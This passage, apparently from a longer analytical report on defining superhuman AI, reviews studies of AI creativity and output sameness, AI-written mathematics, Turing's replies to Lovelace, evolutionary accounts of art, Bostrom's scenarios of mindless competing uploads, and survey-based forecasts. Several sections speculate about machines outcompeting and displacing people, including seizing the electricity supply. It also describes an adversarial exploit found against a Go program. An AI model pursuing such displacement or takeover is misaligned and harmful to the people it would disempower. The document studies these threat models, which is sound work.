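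Telling people who made a work often changes their opinion of it. Chen and colleagues review experiments in which people liked the same painting or piece of music less when it was labeled as AI-made. But the effect doesn't always appear. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers rated short stories 4.72 on average when they were labeled as written by a person, 4.52 when labeled as written by AI, and 4.37 when unlabeled. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

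AI models are now much better than most people at recognising AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could name the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The texts included short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. So a text can fool a reader and still have a recognisable machine style. Someone who reads only one poem is unlikely to notice this style, or to know whether the model has written the same poem for everybody else.

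### The same story again

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models write 50 metaphors about time each. Most compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The researchers also gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a self-help motto, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave the same answer word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

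In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) criticise this work mainly for lacking a suitable baseline. Answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will seem similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and perhaps people would mention rivers a lot too.

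This criticism casts more doubt on the measurement than on the basic observation. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors mentioned a river. The rest included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles, so the models can produce other ideas. Of the 12 topics the researchers tried, time produced some of the least varied metaphors.

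Other studies do compare models with people. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to both and found that answers from different models were much more alike than those from different people. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found the same for stories written in response to prompts from an online forum. The most advanced models in particular tended towards one generic plot, which resembled individual human stories but did not reflect the variety among them. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that the pattern generally holds across languages.

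Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how much of the range of human answers the models miss. They counted a person's answer as covered if at least one model answer came close to it in meaning. At the more random of two settings, the models covered about half of the human answers on each of three tasks, while a second, equally large group of people covered nearly 90%. The models did worst with unusual answers, such as Harry Potter fan fiction passages that were fragmentary or included characters from outside the books. Yang and colleagues tested only fairly small, openly available models, so the exact figures may not apply to the best current systems.

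Advanced models also repeat themselves when people give them little direction. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) describes how they keep returning to a few names, places and occupations, including a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Copying what is most common in the training data doesn't explain this. The researchers could inspect the training data of one model. Fewer than 4% of the stories in its later stages of training contained any of 11 unusual words typical of such tales, yet those stories strongly influenced what the model wrote.

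The comparison with people is not entirely fair. A model starts each conversation with no memory of the last, so asking it for 50 stories is like asking one novelist for a story 50 times and erasing her memory after each one. She might repeat herself too. On the word task, GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70% of its lists, while the most common word among 100,000 people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. This shows that GPT-4's lists vary less than a population's, but not that they vary less than one person's would. The similarity between different companies' models is harder to explain by a lack of memory, because different people don't usually write the same story.

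Each item in a collection can be good even if the collection is repetitive. If 800 out of 1,000 poets compare time to a river, each of their poems may still be good, but the last few hundred add little that is new. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes the same pattern in stories people write with AI. Readers rate these stories as more creative than stories by people working alone, but they are also more alike. *AI and jobs* (2025) reviews an extreme case in which people's ideas for a new toy were all distinct from one another, but only 6% of ChatGPT's were.

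A machine whose work varies little in quality can also win most comparisons with people even when the best human work is better. Suppose readers score stories from 0 to 10. People's stories average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while a machine's average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a random machine story would beat a random human one in about 74% of blind comparisons. But the best of 100 human stories would score about 8.8, and the best of 100 machine stories only about 7.3, so an editor looking for one outstanding story would do better to read the human ones.

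It is unclear how much of this uniformity comes from the models and how much from the way people use them. D K and Hatzel found that raising the temperature or telling a model what to avoid made little difference. By contrast, in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), researchers had a model suggest plots as ten different characters, and people who used these plots wrote stories at least as varied as those by people without AI. However, the variety was partly the researchers' doing, since they thought of using the characters.

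### Solving open problems

Taste matters much less in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether anybody likes it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, grouped into 372 families. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and a claimed advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

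Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, as saying that a person who proved the Riemann result would receive "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Many of the proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so people mainly have to confirm that their formal statements match the original problems. OpenAI admits that the proofs without Lean versions may contain errors.

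Some of them evidently did. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI retracted or amended several manuscripts within days. Its author, a mathematician, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one prominent result, and its reply described the result as "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence against the result, since GPT-5.6 Sol can be wrong too. A colleague found another paper so hard to follow that he would have thrown it away if he were reviewing it as a journal editor.

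We also don't know exactly how much help the model had. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one agent answering a single prompt, but it didn't publish the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises treating this claim as unverified until others can repeat the work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that the Riemann work didn't follow the usual procedure and that people edited the manuscript to make it more readable.

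Even if only the computer-checked proofs are correct, the model has still shown a great deal of novelty in solving problems. Many failures among 4,000 attempts wouldn't change that, since mathematicians also fail at most of the hard problems they try.

Checking that a result is correct can be easier than establishing whether it was new and whose it was. In September 2026 OpenAI published a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on it, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

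A similar dispute arose in biology the same month. Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed, but it didn't make the discovery alone. In either dispute, an outsider would need to know what the model had seen before it answered, which the finished proof or enzyme doesn't reveal.

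Mathematicians usually want to understand why a statement is true as well as know that it is. Even a correct and original proof may not give them that understanding, for example if no one can follow it. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems with AI threatened the purpose of mathematics.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

One of the oldest doubts about creative machines is whether their ideas are their own. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never finished. In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

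In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's claim that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could not originate anything. He first pointed out, following the physicist Douglas Hartree, that she was describing only that machine. She had no evidence that machines could think for themselves, but this doesn't show that none ever could.

He then considered two ways of restating the objection. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked how anyone can be sure that their own original work didn't grow from what they were taught, or from following well-known general principles. The other is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing said that machines often surprised him, usually because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what they would do. Someone who knows all the rules of chess can still be astonished by a game, because knowing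 a fact doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from it, though we tend to assume it does.

If even a few of the new proofs are correct, the literal version of Lovelace's objection no longer applies. OpenAI's researchers could order the model to prove a statement, but they couldn't have told it how, because they didn't know. Turing also expected that people would one day teach machines rather than program every step, often with little idea of what was going on inside, which is roughly how companies train language models.

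Part of the objection still holds, because choosing what to make is a large part of an artist's work. Somebody at OpenAI decided that those 4,000 problems were worth trying, and in most of the writing studies researchers chose the subject, form and length. When researchers left more of the choice to the models, the models wrote about Elias and his lighthouse.

### Experience, intent and an audience

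Some people think that art requires more than originality. In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, not by arranging the right words by chance. Leo Tolstoy had argued in *What Is Art?* that artists deliberately pass on feelings they have lived through so that others share them. By his standard, a poem about grief by someone who has never lost anything is at most a clever imitation of art.

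Someone who wants only a pleasing poem can judge it by its words, which are the same whoever wrote them. That works less well for a love letter. If a woman learns that her husband had a chatbot write his letters, she has lost what she valued most about them, even though the words haven't changed. People who think less of a painting after learning that AI made it may be prejudiced, or they may care about the painter the way she cares about her husband. The studies of labels can measure how much knowing the maker matters to people, but not whether it should.

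Turing replied to Jefferson that we can't feel anybody else's emotions either. We assume other people think, mostly because of how they behave. He proposed questioning the machine about its sonnet, for instance asking whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". He thought most people would accept that the machine understood what it had written if it answered sensibly throughout.

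That test was stronger in 1950 than it is now. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people discuss poems and their own feelings, so we would expect them to give sensible answers whether or not they feel anything. People's reactions to a work don't help either, since Chen and colleagues' respondents were often sure that a person had made the AI-generated picture they loved.

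"Experience" here could mean having lived through events, which is easy to check from the author's history. A language model that describes its grandmother's kitchen is inventing it, because it never had a grandmother. "Experience" could also mean feeling something while writing, which none of these tests can detect because they use only the finished work.

Intent is easier to investigate, because a system with an aim should behave differently from one without. Researchers could give a model plenty of time and no subject, then see whether it chooses something to say, throws away drafts that don't express it, and sticks with it when a user suggests something easier. A sceptic could reply that any such aims came from the company that trained the model, though Turing would presumably have answered that people's aims also have a source.

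Writing for an audience involves knowing how readers will react and wanting to reach them. Blind judgements partly test the knowledge but not the desire, because a model that predicts readers' reactions well may please them without wanting anything. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, for example, the researchers set the aim.

### Whether the premise still holds

Real systems no longer closely resemble the imaginary machine. Thousands of people have picked AI-generated pictures as their favourites, and trained writers have preferred a model's passages to their colleagues'. If "lacks human-style creativity" means that a machine can't make new things that people value, the phrase no longer described AI by late 2026, at least for pictures, poems and short passages of prose. The studies of fiction used short works, so they don't show whether AI can write a novel that readers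 would value as much as a good human one.

The phrase "lacks human-style creativity" is more accurate if it refers to range. Models still produce less varied work than people do as a group, and on the word task the best people beat every model that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tested. This could change quickly, since those models date from June 2025 or earlier and prompts can already make outputs more varied. These limits also may not distinguish AI from an individual person, since most people aren't highly original and don't give a different answer each time they're asked the same question.

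If human-style creativity requires drawing on a life, today's language models lack it, however good their work becomes, because they haven't had a life. Whether they feel anything is a separate question. Vallor may be right that they don't, but none of the results in mathematics or fiction confirms it.

Anyone who includes creativity in a capacity definition therefore has to specify whether they mean valued work, a wide range of work, or work that comes from someone's life. Current systems would meet the first standard in some arts, probably fail the second for now, and fail the third for as long as they have no lives to draw on. Real systems also have almost the opposite strengths to the imaginary machine's. Some of their pictures and prose please people who don't know that an AI made them, but Luna's shop in San Francisco was still losing money.

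## Checking whether a system could win without being creative

A machine that wins every contest but makes art nobody values might be impossible to build. If winning requires creativity, the debate over whether to call this machine superhuman is about something that could never exist. Whether winning requires making art and whether it requires finding new solutions to problems are separate questions, because people's reasons for singing may have little to do with their reasons for inventing pumps.

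### Why people make art

Art puzzles evolutionary biologists because it takes time and energy that people could spend on finding food or raising children. We would expect natural selection to get rid of such a habit unless it brought some benefit, yet people in every known culture sing, tell stories and decorate things. If art helped our ancestors to compete, a machine that can't make it might lack something useful.

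In *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that art helped our ancestors attract mates, and compares it to the peacock's tail. A sick or starving peacock can't grow a large tail, so a peahen that picks a large-tailed mate will probably get a healthy one. Biologists call this the handicap principle. Miller thinks music, art and humour advertise the brain in the same way. About half of our genes affect how the brain grows, so a witty conversation reveals a good deal about the speaker's genes. Men and women are both choosy about long-term partners, which would explain why both show off.

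Bowerbirds are the main animal parallel in Miller's *Aesthetic fitness* (2001). The male golden bowerbird is nine inches long and builds a gazebo-like bower up to nine feet high. Females tour the bowers, mate with the best builders and raise their chicks in nests of their own, so the bower serves only to attract mates. Miller finds similar extravagance in human speech. The average person knows about 60,000 words, although the 850 words of Basic English, an artificial language, are enough for trade, threats and even an astronomy textbook.

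Researchers disagree about how well the evidence fits the idea that creativity evolved for courtship. Novaes and Natividade (2023), in *The sexual selection of creativity*, conclude that creativity has the traits expected if it did, including an advantage in mating. But *How music-induced emotions affect sexual attraction* cites a study of more than 10,000 Swedish twins in which musical people had, if anything, less success in mating. *How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction* cautions against reading too much into twin data on this question, because most of the measures came from surveys with other purposes. *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts* notes that courtship also doesn't explain why people make music at work, in mourning and before battle.

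Straffon (2021), in *The Peacock Fallacy*, agrees that art is a signal that takes a lot of effort or wealth to produce, but doubts that it reveals good genes. Her evidence suggests that people choose partners mainly for direct benefits, such as resources, protection and status. One study designed to show that creativity is attractive found that people valued artistic success, measured by social status, more than skill. Straffon therefore draws on the economist Thorstein Veblen, who observed in 1899 that the rich display their position by spending money on useless things. Art of this kind impresses allies and rivals as well as lovers. She suggests that it began with personal ornaments that showed group membership, which would have helped people cooperate with friends and avoid fights with strangers.

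The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks art has no evolutionary function of its own. In *How much art can a brain take?* (1999), he compares it to strawberry cheesecake. We enjoy cheesecake because we evolved a taste for ripe fruit, fats and fresh water, and cooks found a way to pack these pleasures into one dish. Similarly, painters and novelists give us concentrated doses of the landscapes, faces and gossip that were worth our ancestors' attention.

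Pinker, in *We Make Art Because We Can*, also asks anyone who disagrees to work out, without looking at people, what an engineer would need to build to achieve some goal, and then check whether people have it. Depth perception passes this test, because geometry shows that two eyes could measure distance, and people do use them that way. The claim that music evolved to bond groups fails, in his view, because no engineer would have predicted that singing creates bonds. He objects to the courtship explanation because most artists are people like the pensioner who paints on Sundays or the teacher who gives children trombone lessons, and few of them are trying to attract anybody.

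He connects art with the desire for status, but *A 150 years' celebration of Darwin's book on human evolution* describes three decades of Brazilian university applications in which people applying for artistic courses rarely mentioned prestige. Applicants may not know their motives, though, or may not want to admit them on a form.

In *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*, Savage, Loui and colleagues (2021) defend the view that Pinker rejects. A steady beat and repeated patterns make sounds easy to predict, so people can sing and dance together, which makes them feel closer. Music can bond more people at once than grooming, which other primates rely on. Savage and colleagues think music started as a cultural invention and that genes for musical ability then spread because people who joined in gained allies, much as dairy farming led some populations to evolve the ability to digest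 milk as adults.

A rival group led by Samuel Mehr argues that group music only advertises bonds that already exist, for instance to warn off enemies. Savage, Loui and colleagues reply in *Toward inclusive theories of the evolution of musicality* that a steady beat would be an odd way to show off long practice, because it makes it easy for an outsider to join in. Their own theory covers courtship, lullabies and war songs, and Fritz (2021) warns in *Is the MSB hypothesis (music as a coevolved system for social bonding)* that such a broad theory will be hard to test.

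### What a machine could do without

If Miller is right that art began as a way to attract mates, the imaginary machine lacks the original reason to make it, and being unable to make art would not put it at a disadvantage in that respect. People still choose among machines as customers and investors, but a firm that wants a cheaper supplier will ask for prices and references rather than art.

Prestige could matter to a machine that deals with people, who may prefer a famous partner to an unknown one. But a rich machine can buy prestige without creative talent, for example by funding an opera house or collecting art. Pinker mentions a heart-shaped sculpture by Jeff Koons that sold for $23.6 million in 2007, and the buyer didn't have to know how to make it.

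According to the by-product account, art doesn't help a system compete, but the abilities behind it might. A system might write bad novels because it has trouble predicting people, which could also explain a failure to see why Benny Hill is funny. Or it might just lack practice at writing novels, so we would have to test the underlying abilities directly.

Whether a machine needs to bond depends on who its allies are. Copies of one program with the same goal don't need to sing together to trust each other, and different programs might rely on contracts or inspect each other's code. But as long as people issue the licences and run the power stations, a machine has an advantage if people like it, though good service or persuasive messages might be enough to win them over.

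Miller says creativity may also have helped people by making them unpredictable, which is useful in many contests. A hare that always turns left, for example, will soon get caught. He suggests that brain mechanisms for surprising rivals later helped people amuse lovers. A machine can get the same protection against rivals from a random number generator.

All these arguments use why art began to infer whether a competitor needs it now. That inference is unreliable because a trait can arise for one reason and become useful for another. Music may have begun in courtship and later kept armies united, though *Love songs and serenades* suggests the order may have been the reverse.

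### Bostrom's two worlds without art

In 2004, Bostrom described how competition might eliminate art from the world. He was arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading to good things because it has led from microbes to people. Evolution's good record may be luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, everyone able to think about the question would live on one of the others and look back on a history of progress.

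In his first scenario, the mindless outsourcers, engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software. These uploads can copy themselves. Researchers gradually learn to separate the parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so the standards spread. An upload then has little reason to know arithmetic when it can rent the skill to do its accounts. Later it rents language skills too, and eventually it pays an executive module to manage its personal life. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, as some people like to knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose ground.

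Eventually there may be no human-like minds left. The economy might contain structures far more intelligent than anything alive today, none of them conscious. Bostrom says such a society would in a sense be uninhabited, because nobody would be there to benefit from its wealth.

The blog post *ems evolve* (2017) explains why each upload might agree to give up features it cares about. Suppose you can give up one millionth of the features you care about and get twice as much of all the others. This looks like a good trade, and a similar offer will look good tomorrow. If every trade removes a millionth of the remaining features, half are gone after about 693,000 trades.

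The second scenario is all work and no fun. Minds stay conscious but spend their time on drudgery, such as improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Nobody jokes, dances or reads novels, because anyone who did would fall behind.

Bostrom's explanation for this begins with population. Average incomes have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. Uploads could double their numbers in days, faster than any economy could grow, so their income would fall until it barely paid for the computers that ran them. Suppose an upload earns 100 units a week by working all the time and needs 95 to keep running. If it spends a tenth of its time on poetry, it earns 90 and can't keep running, while an upload with no interest in poetry survives and makes more copies of itself.

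This contest is harsher than the one the imaginary machine has entered so far. People today can write poems in their spare time because most earn more than they need to stay alive. A business under less pressure can also keep a few unprofitable habits. The argument applies once competition is so intense that no competitor can survive any waste.

### Whether display would survive

Many animals waste resources on displays even though they compete intensely, so advanced minds might do the same. If art shows off qualities that others can't see, uploaded minds might keep making it for that reason. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would preserve what we value.

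The first is that uploads would reproduce by copying themselves, whereas much of the display in nature exists to attract mates. This is a good reply to Miller but a weaker one to Straffon, because a mind that never mates may still want to impress an employer.

Advanced minds might also have ways to prove their worth that take fewer resources. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and in future an auditor might be able to inspect a mind directly. Inspection would work for savings or memory, which exist at the time, but it is harder to see how it could establish that someone will have good ideas next year. The best evidence of that may still be a record of past ideas, which might include art.

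Even if display survived, it might take forms that nobody would miss, instead of beautiful ones like a nightingale's song. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that future competition will reward such behaviour. His argument shows that winning without art is a coherent possibility and gives a mechanism for it, but doesn't show that it is likely.

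He also points out that laws partly determine which minds are fit. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their human interests, which might help those minds prosper. A single country that tried this would lose ground to countries that didn't, so he thinks it would take a worldwide authority. If one existed, art could help a competitor win simply because the rules rewarded it.

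Bostrom argues that even if the outsourcers are fitter, it doesn't follow that they deserve to inherit the world. If a new disease killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter than mammals, but nobody would conclude that their victory was good. The example doesn't undermine definitions of "superhuman" based on success, since these needn't express esteem, but it does show that winning alone doesn't make the winner better than us.

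### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom himself raises the objection that minds may not be so easy to divide into separate modules. A language module might work well only with the mathematical module that developed alongside it, and both might have to fit the module that makes decisions. The most efficient unit could then be about the size of a human mind. He points to the economics of firms, which do some jobs themselves because finding, briefing and checking a contractor costs more than it saves, and uploads would face similar costs. Those costs could fall a long way, though, if modules followed common standards and could exchange information as quickly as parts of one brain.

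The economist Robin Hanson accepts much of the economic forecast but objects to the horror at it. *Superintelligence 18*, a set of notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, quotes him comparing people who reject a future of uploads to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values. Hanson thinks such parents should get to know their children first. The parents may find that what they took for a basic value, such as willingness to fight in a war, was only an opinion they had picked up.

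In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines uploads that earn little and work most of their waking hours but are still recognisably human. He expects engineers to copy brains long before they understand them well enough to remove the parts that don't help uploads earn money, so uploads would go on joking and falling in love. There is some historical support for this view. More than 30,000 years ago, people who can't have been rich by our standards still found time to paint mammoths and lions in the Chauvet cave in France.

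But Bostrom's uploads can edit their own minds, unlike those painters. If Hanson is right about engineering, art is safe only until someone learns to take a brain apart. His point also doesn't help the imaginary machine's human rivals, because that machine isn't a copied brain and may never have had an interest in art. Hanson's comparison with parents is about whether we should mind, so someone could accept it completely and still agree with Bostrom that competitors without art might win.

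### Deutsch on the need for explanations

It is harder to imagine a machine winning if it never has a new idea of any kind. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch gives the best-known argument that such a machine would lack general intelligence. He thinks general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, meaning accounts of what exists and why it behaves as it does.

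Deutsch thinks machines could have this ability, because the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical process, and a brain is a physical process. But he doubts that a machine could acquire it by looking for patterns in its experience and extending them. His example is the calendar. On thousands of days in a row he saw dates whose year began with 19, and then one day the year began with 20. A machine that only extended the pattern would have predicted another 19. Deutsch understood how calendars work, so the change didn't surprise him, and he expected to wait 17,000 years for the next year beginning with 19, although nobody had ever lived through such a gap.

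Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that people get explanations by guessing and then looking for faults in their guesses. Good explanations have what he calls reach, meaning they apply far beyond the problems that prompted them. Newton wanted to explain the motions of the moon and planets, and engineers now use his theory to send spacecraft where nothing from Earth has been.

Deutsch's argument about intelligence also has a consequence for competition. Suppose a trading machine has learned that people buy more petrol every summer, and then electric cars become cheap. Someone who understands why people bought petrol can work out what they will buy next. The machine has only the old pattern, so it keeps ordering petrol and might lose everything after winning for twenty years.

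This is plausible, but it assumes that the people involved understand the change soon enough. Creative people run nearly every company, and companies still go bankrupt when conditions change. People who are able to find an explanation may not find it before the money runs out.

Deutsch also thinks science and art come from the same ability. If he is right, a machine that could explain anything could also learn to write a good novel, and the imaginary machine's failure would be temporary or a matter of taste. He would then doubt that anything could find new solutions to problems without limit and still be permanently incapable of art.

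### New designs without a mind

Natural selection, which Pinker calls "design without a designer", produces new designs without understanding anything. It has created eyes, wings and the immune system, and it still solves new problems. If ten billion bacteria meet an unfamiliar antibiotic, and each has a one-in-100-million chance of carrying a mutation that protects it, about 100 will survive without knowing how the drug works. Their descendants will soon fill the space that the others left.

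The bacterial line adapted by finding this solution, but almost all of its members, nearly ten billion bacteria, died. A developer with a million copies of a machine can learn this way, especially if the copies make their mistakes in a simulation, but a company that owns only one can't, because the first serious mistake may ruin it.

Deutsch accepts that evolution creates knowledge, but he thinks this knowledge has little reach. Selection can only favour something that already works a little better than its rivals. It can't prepare a species for an asteroid that arrives once in 100 million years, because no animal gains anything from being slightly ready for one. People can prepare, because they have a theory of how asteroids move. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

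AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, shows what fast trial and error can do. One of its neural networks learned to predict experts' moves from records of human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Another estimated who was winning. During a game, the program used both networks to search through possible continuations.

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On its 37th move in the second game, it placed a stone so far from the edge of the board that commentators suspected a mistake. Its network estimated the chance of a human expert playing there at about one in 10,000, but its search found that the move worked. AlphaGo won the game and later the match, four games to one. Lee said afterwards that the move had persuaded him that AlphaGo was creative.

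AlphaGo's Move 37 was new and it worked, though AlphaGo could not explain why it was good. This refutes the claim that only explanations lead to new solutions. It barely weakens Deutsch's broader argument, because the rules of Go never change and AlphaGo could practise any number of times without risk. In Boden's terms, AlphaGo explored an existing style of thinking without transforming it.

Even within fixed rules, such a program can have weaknesses that nobody suspects. In the fourth game of the match, Lee found an unusual move, AlphaGo misjudged the position, and Lee won. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games. The program was far stronger than any person when its opponents played in the usual way. Pelrine instead slowly surrounded its stones with a large loop while drawing its play elsewhere, a tactic that would not work against a decent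 human player. Researchers had found the weakness by training another program to search for it.

Today's language models are less confined than AlphaGo. A correct proof of an open problem gives a reason for its result, so the recent mathematical manuscripts come closer to what Deutsch asks for. But a business facing a new kind of competitor can't have a computer check its answer the way a mathematician can.

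### When an uncreative machine keeps winning

A system can win without making art where the people who control the prize don't care about art, or where the winner can pay someone else to make it. It is least able to do so in markets where art is the product.

Whether a system could win without problem-solving novelty depends largely on how stable its environment is. Suppose a machine has excellent methods but can't invent new ones, and that every year there is a 5% chance of a change that makes those methods useless. The chance that it gets through ten years without such a change is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and the chance for fifty years is about 8%. In a market where such changes happen every few months, its methods would soon be useless.

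The length of the contest matters for the same reason. A machine that can't adapt could easily win a six-month sales competition but would probably lose one that lasted a century. However, winning a short contest can sometimes decide a longer one. If the machine gained control of the electricity supply in its second year, people might never get to use the better ideas they had in its tenth. Deutsch's argument is therefore little reassurance if people couldn't try again after losing.

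An uncreative competitor can also take its ideas from others. Businesses do this all the time, and Bostrom's outsourcers would do it with every ability they have. What matters is how long it takes. Suppose people's holdings grow by 8% a year and the machine's by 12%, except that after every change the machine stands still until it has copied people's new methods. If it spends a share *s* of its time standing still, it gains on people in the long run as long as

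(1 − *s*) × ln 1.12 > ln 1.08

which works out at *s* below about 32%. With one such change every ten years, the machine can afford to take just over three years to catch up each time. If people publish their methods, it may need only weeks. If they patent them or keep them secret, it may fall behind, unless it can afford to hire the inventors.

People can also copy machines. Professional Go players have studied the programs that beat them and adopted many of the programs' moves. If people can learn a machine's methods as quickly as it learns theirs, its advantage has to come from something they can't copy, such as speed or low costs.

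A machine that relies on copying people's ideas also has a reason not to displace them entirely. It can keep copying them even as their share of the world's wealth shrinks, as long as they keep inventing things. But if it drives them out altogether, it will have only the methods it had already copied when conditions next change. To last after that, it would need either a very stable world or its own source of new ideas, even one as wasteful as letting millions of its copies try things at random and keeping the few methods that work.

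## Writing a forecast that says which definition it uses

Someone who predicts superhuman AI by 2035 might mean that machines will be able to beat people in business by then, or that they will also write better novels. If machines can succeed in business without writing better novels, they will probably reach these two milestones in different years. The prediction is of little use to readers unless it specifies the milestone.

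### The last ability and the first winning combination

Suppose, for illustration, that AI surpasses people at persuasion in 2027, strategy in 2029, research in 2030 and art in 2036. Under a capacity definition that requires all four abilities, AI becomes superhuman in 2036, when it surpasses people at art. Under a success definition, the date depends on which abilities are enough to outcompete people. If persuasion, strategy and research are enough, AI becomes superhuman in 2030.

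Several different combinations might be enough, so the general rule is:

capacity date = the latest arrival date of any ability on the list

success date = the earliest date on which any winning combination is complete

If persuasion and strategy were enough without research, the success date would be 2029. If people spent most of their money on art, AI might not be able to win without it, and both dates would be 2036. The success date can also be later than the capacity date if winning requires something that isn't on the list. For example, if AI can't win without cheap robots, and those arrive in 2040, it would meet the capacity definition four years before it could outcompete people.

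These dates are for when machines could win, and actually winning would take longer. A machine that could run every company in a country would still have to get licences, raise money, build data centres and persuade customers to leave the firms they know. If that took eight years, machines able to win in 2030 would win in 2038, two years after AI surpassed people at art. Forecasters who define superhuman AI by success should therefore specify whether they mean machines that can outcompete people or machines that already have.

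Uncertainty tends to push the two dates further apart. Suppose a capacity definition requires 50 abilities, and each has an independent 98% chance of arriving by 2050. The chance that all 50 arrive by then is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Having several ways to win raises the chance of success instead. If either of two combinations of abilities would be enough to outcompete people, and each has an independent 50% chance of being complete by 2035, the chance that at least one is complete by then is 75%. Both effects are weaker in practice because one advance in AI often improves many abilities at once.

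### Every task and every occupation

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences about when machines will outperform people at everything. The survey asks this in two ways, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the wording of both. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, engineers could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people.

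These are the years by which respondents, taken together, gave each event a 50% chance:

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. AI Impacts published this round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they don't reflect progress since then. Only about 10% of the invited researchers responded. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

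The two questions seem to describe almost the same event. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If so, the whole 56-year gap comes from how AI Impacts asked the questions. Differences between the people who answered each question are unlikely to explain much of it, because AI Impacts assigns most questions to respondents at random.

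Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving their forecast, only those asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that machines would take over among the last. This second difference may matter more, because someone who has just imagined the last job is already thinking about the last ability machines will gain, whereas someone who reads "every task" may picture a typical task.

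Even the format of the answer can change a forecast substantially. In 2023, some respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving, and others gave its chance of arriving within a set number of years. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second, although the definition was the same. A difference of a decade or two between surveys therefore doesn't show that their definitions matter or that their respondents disagree.

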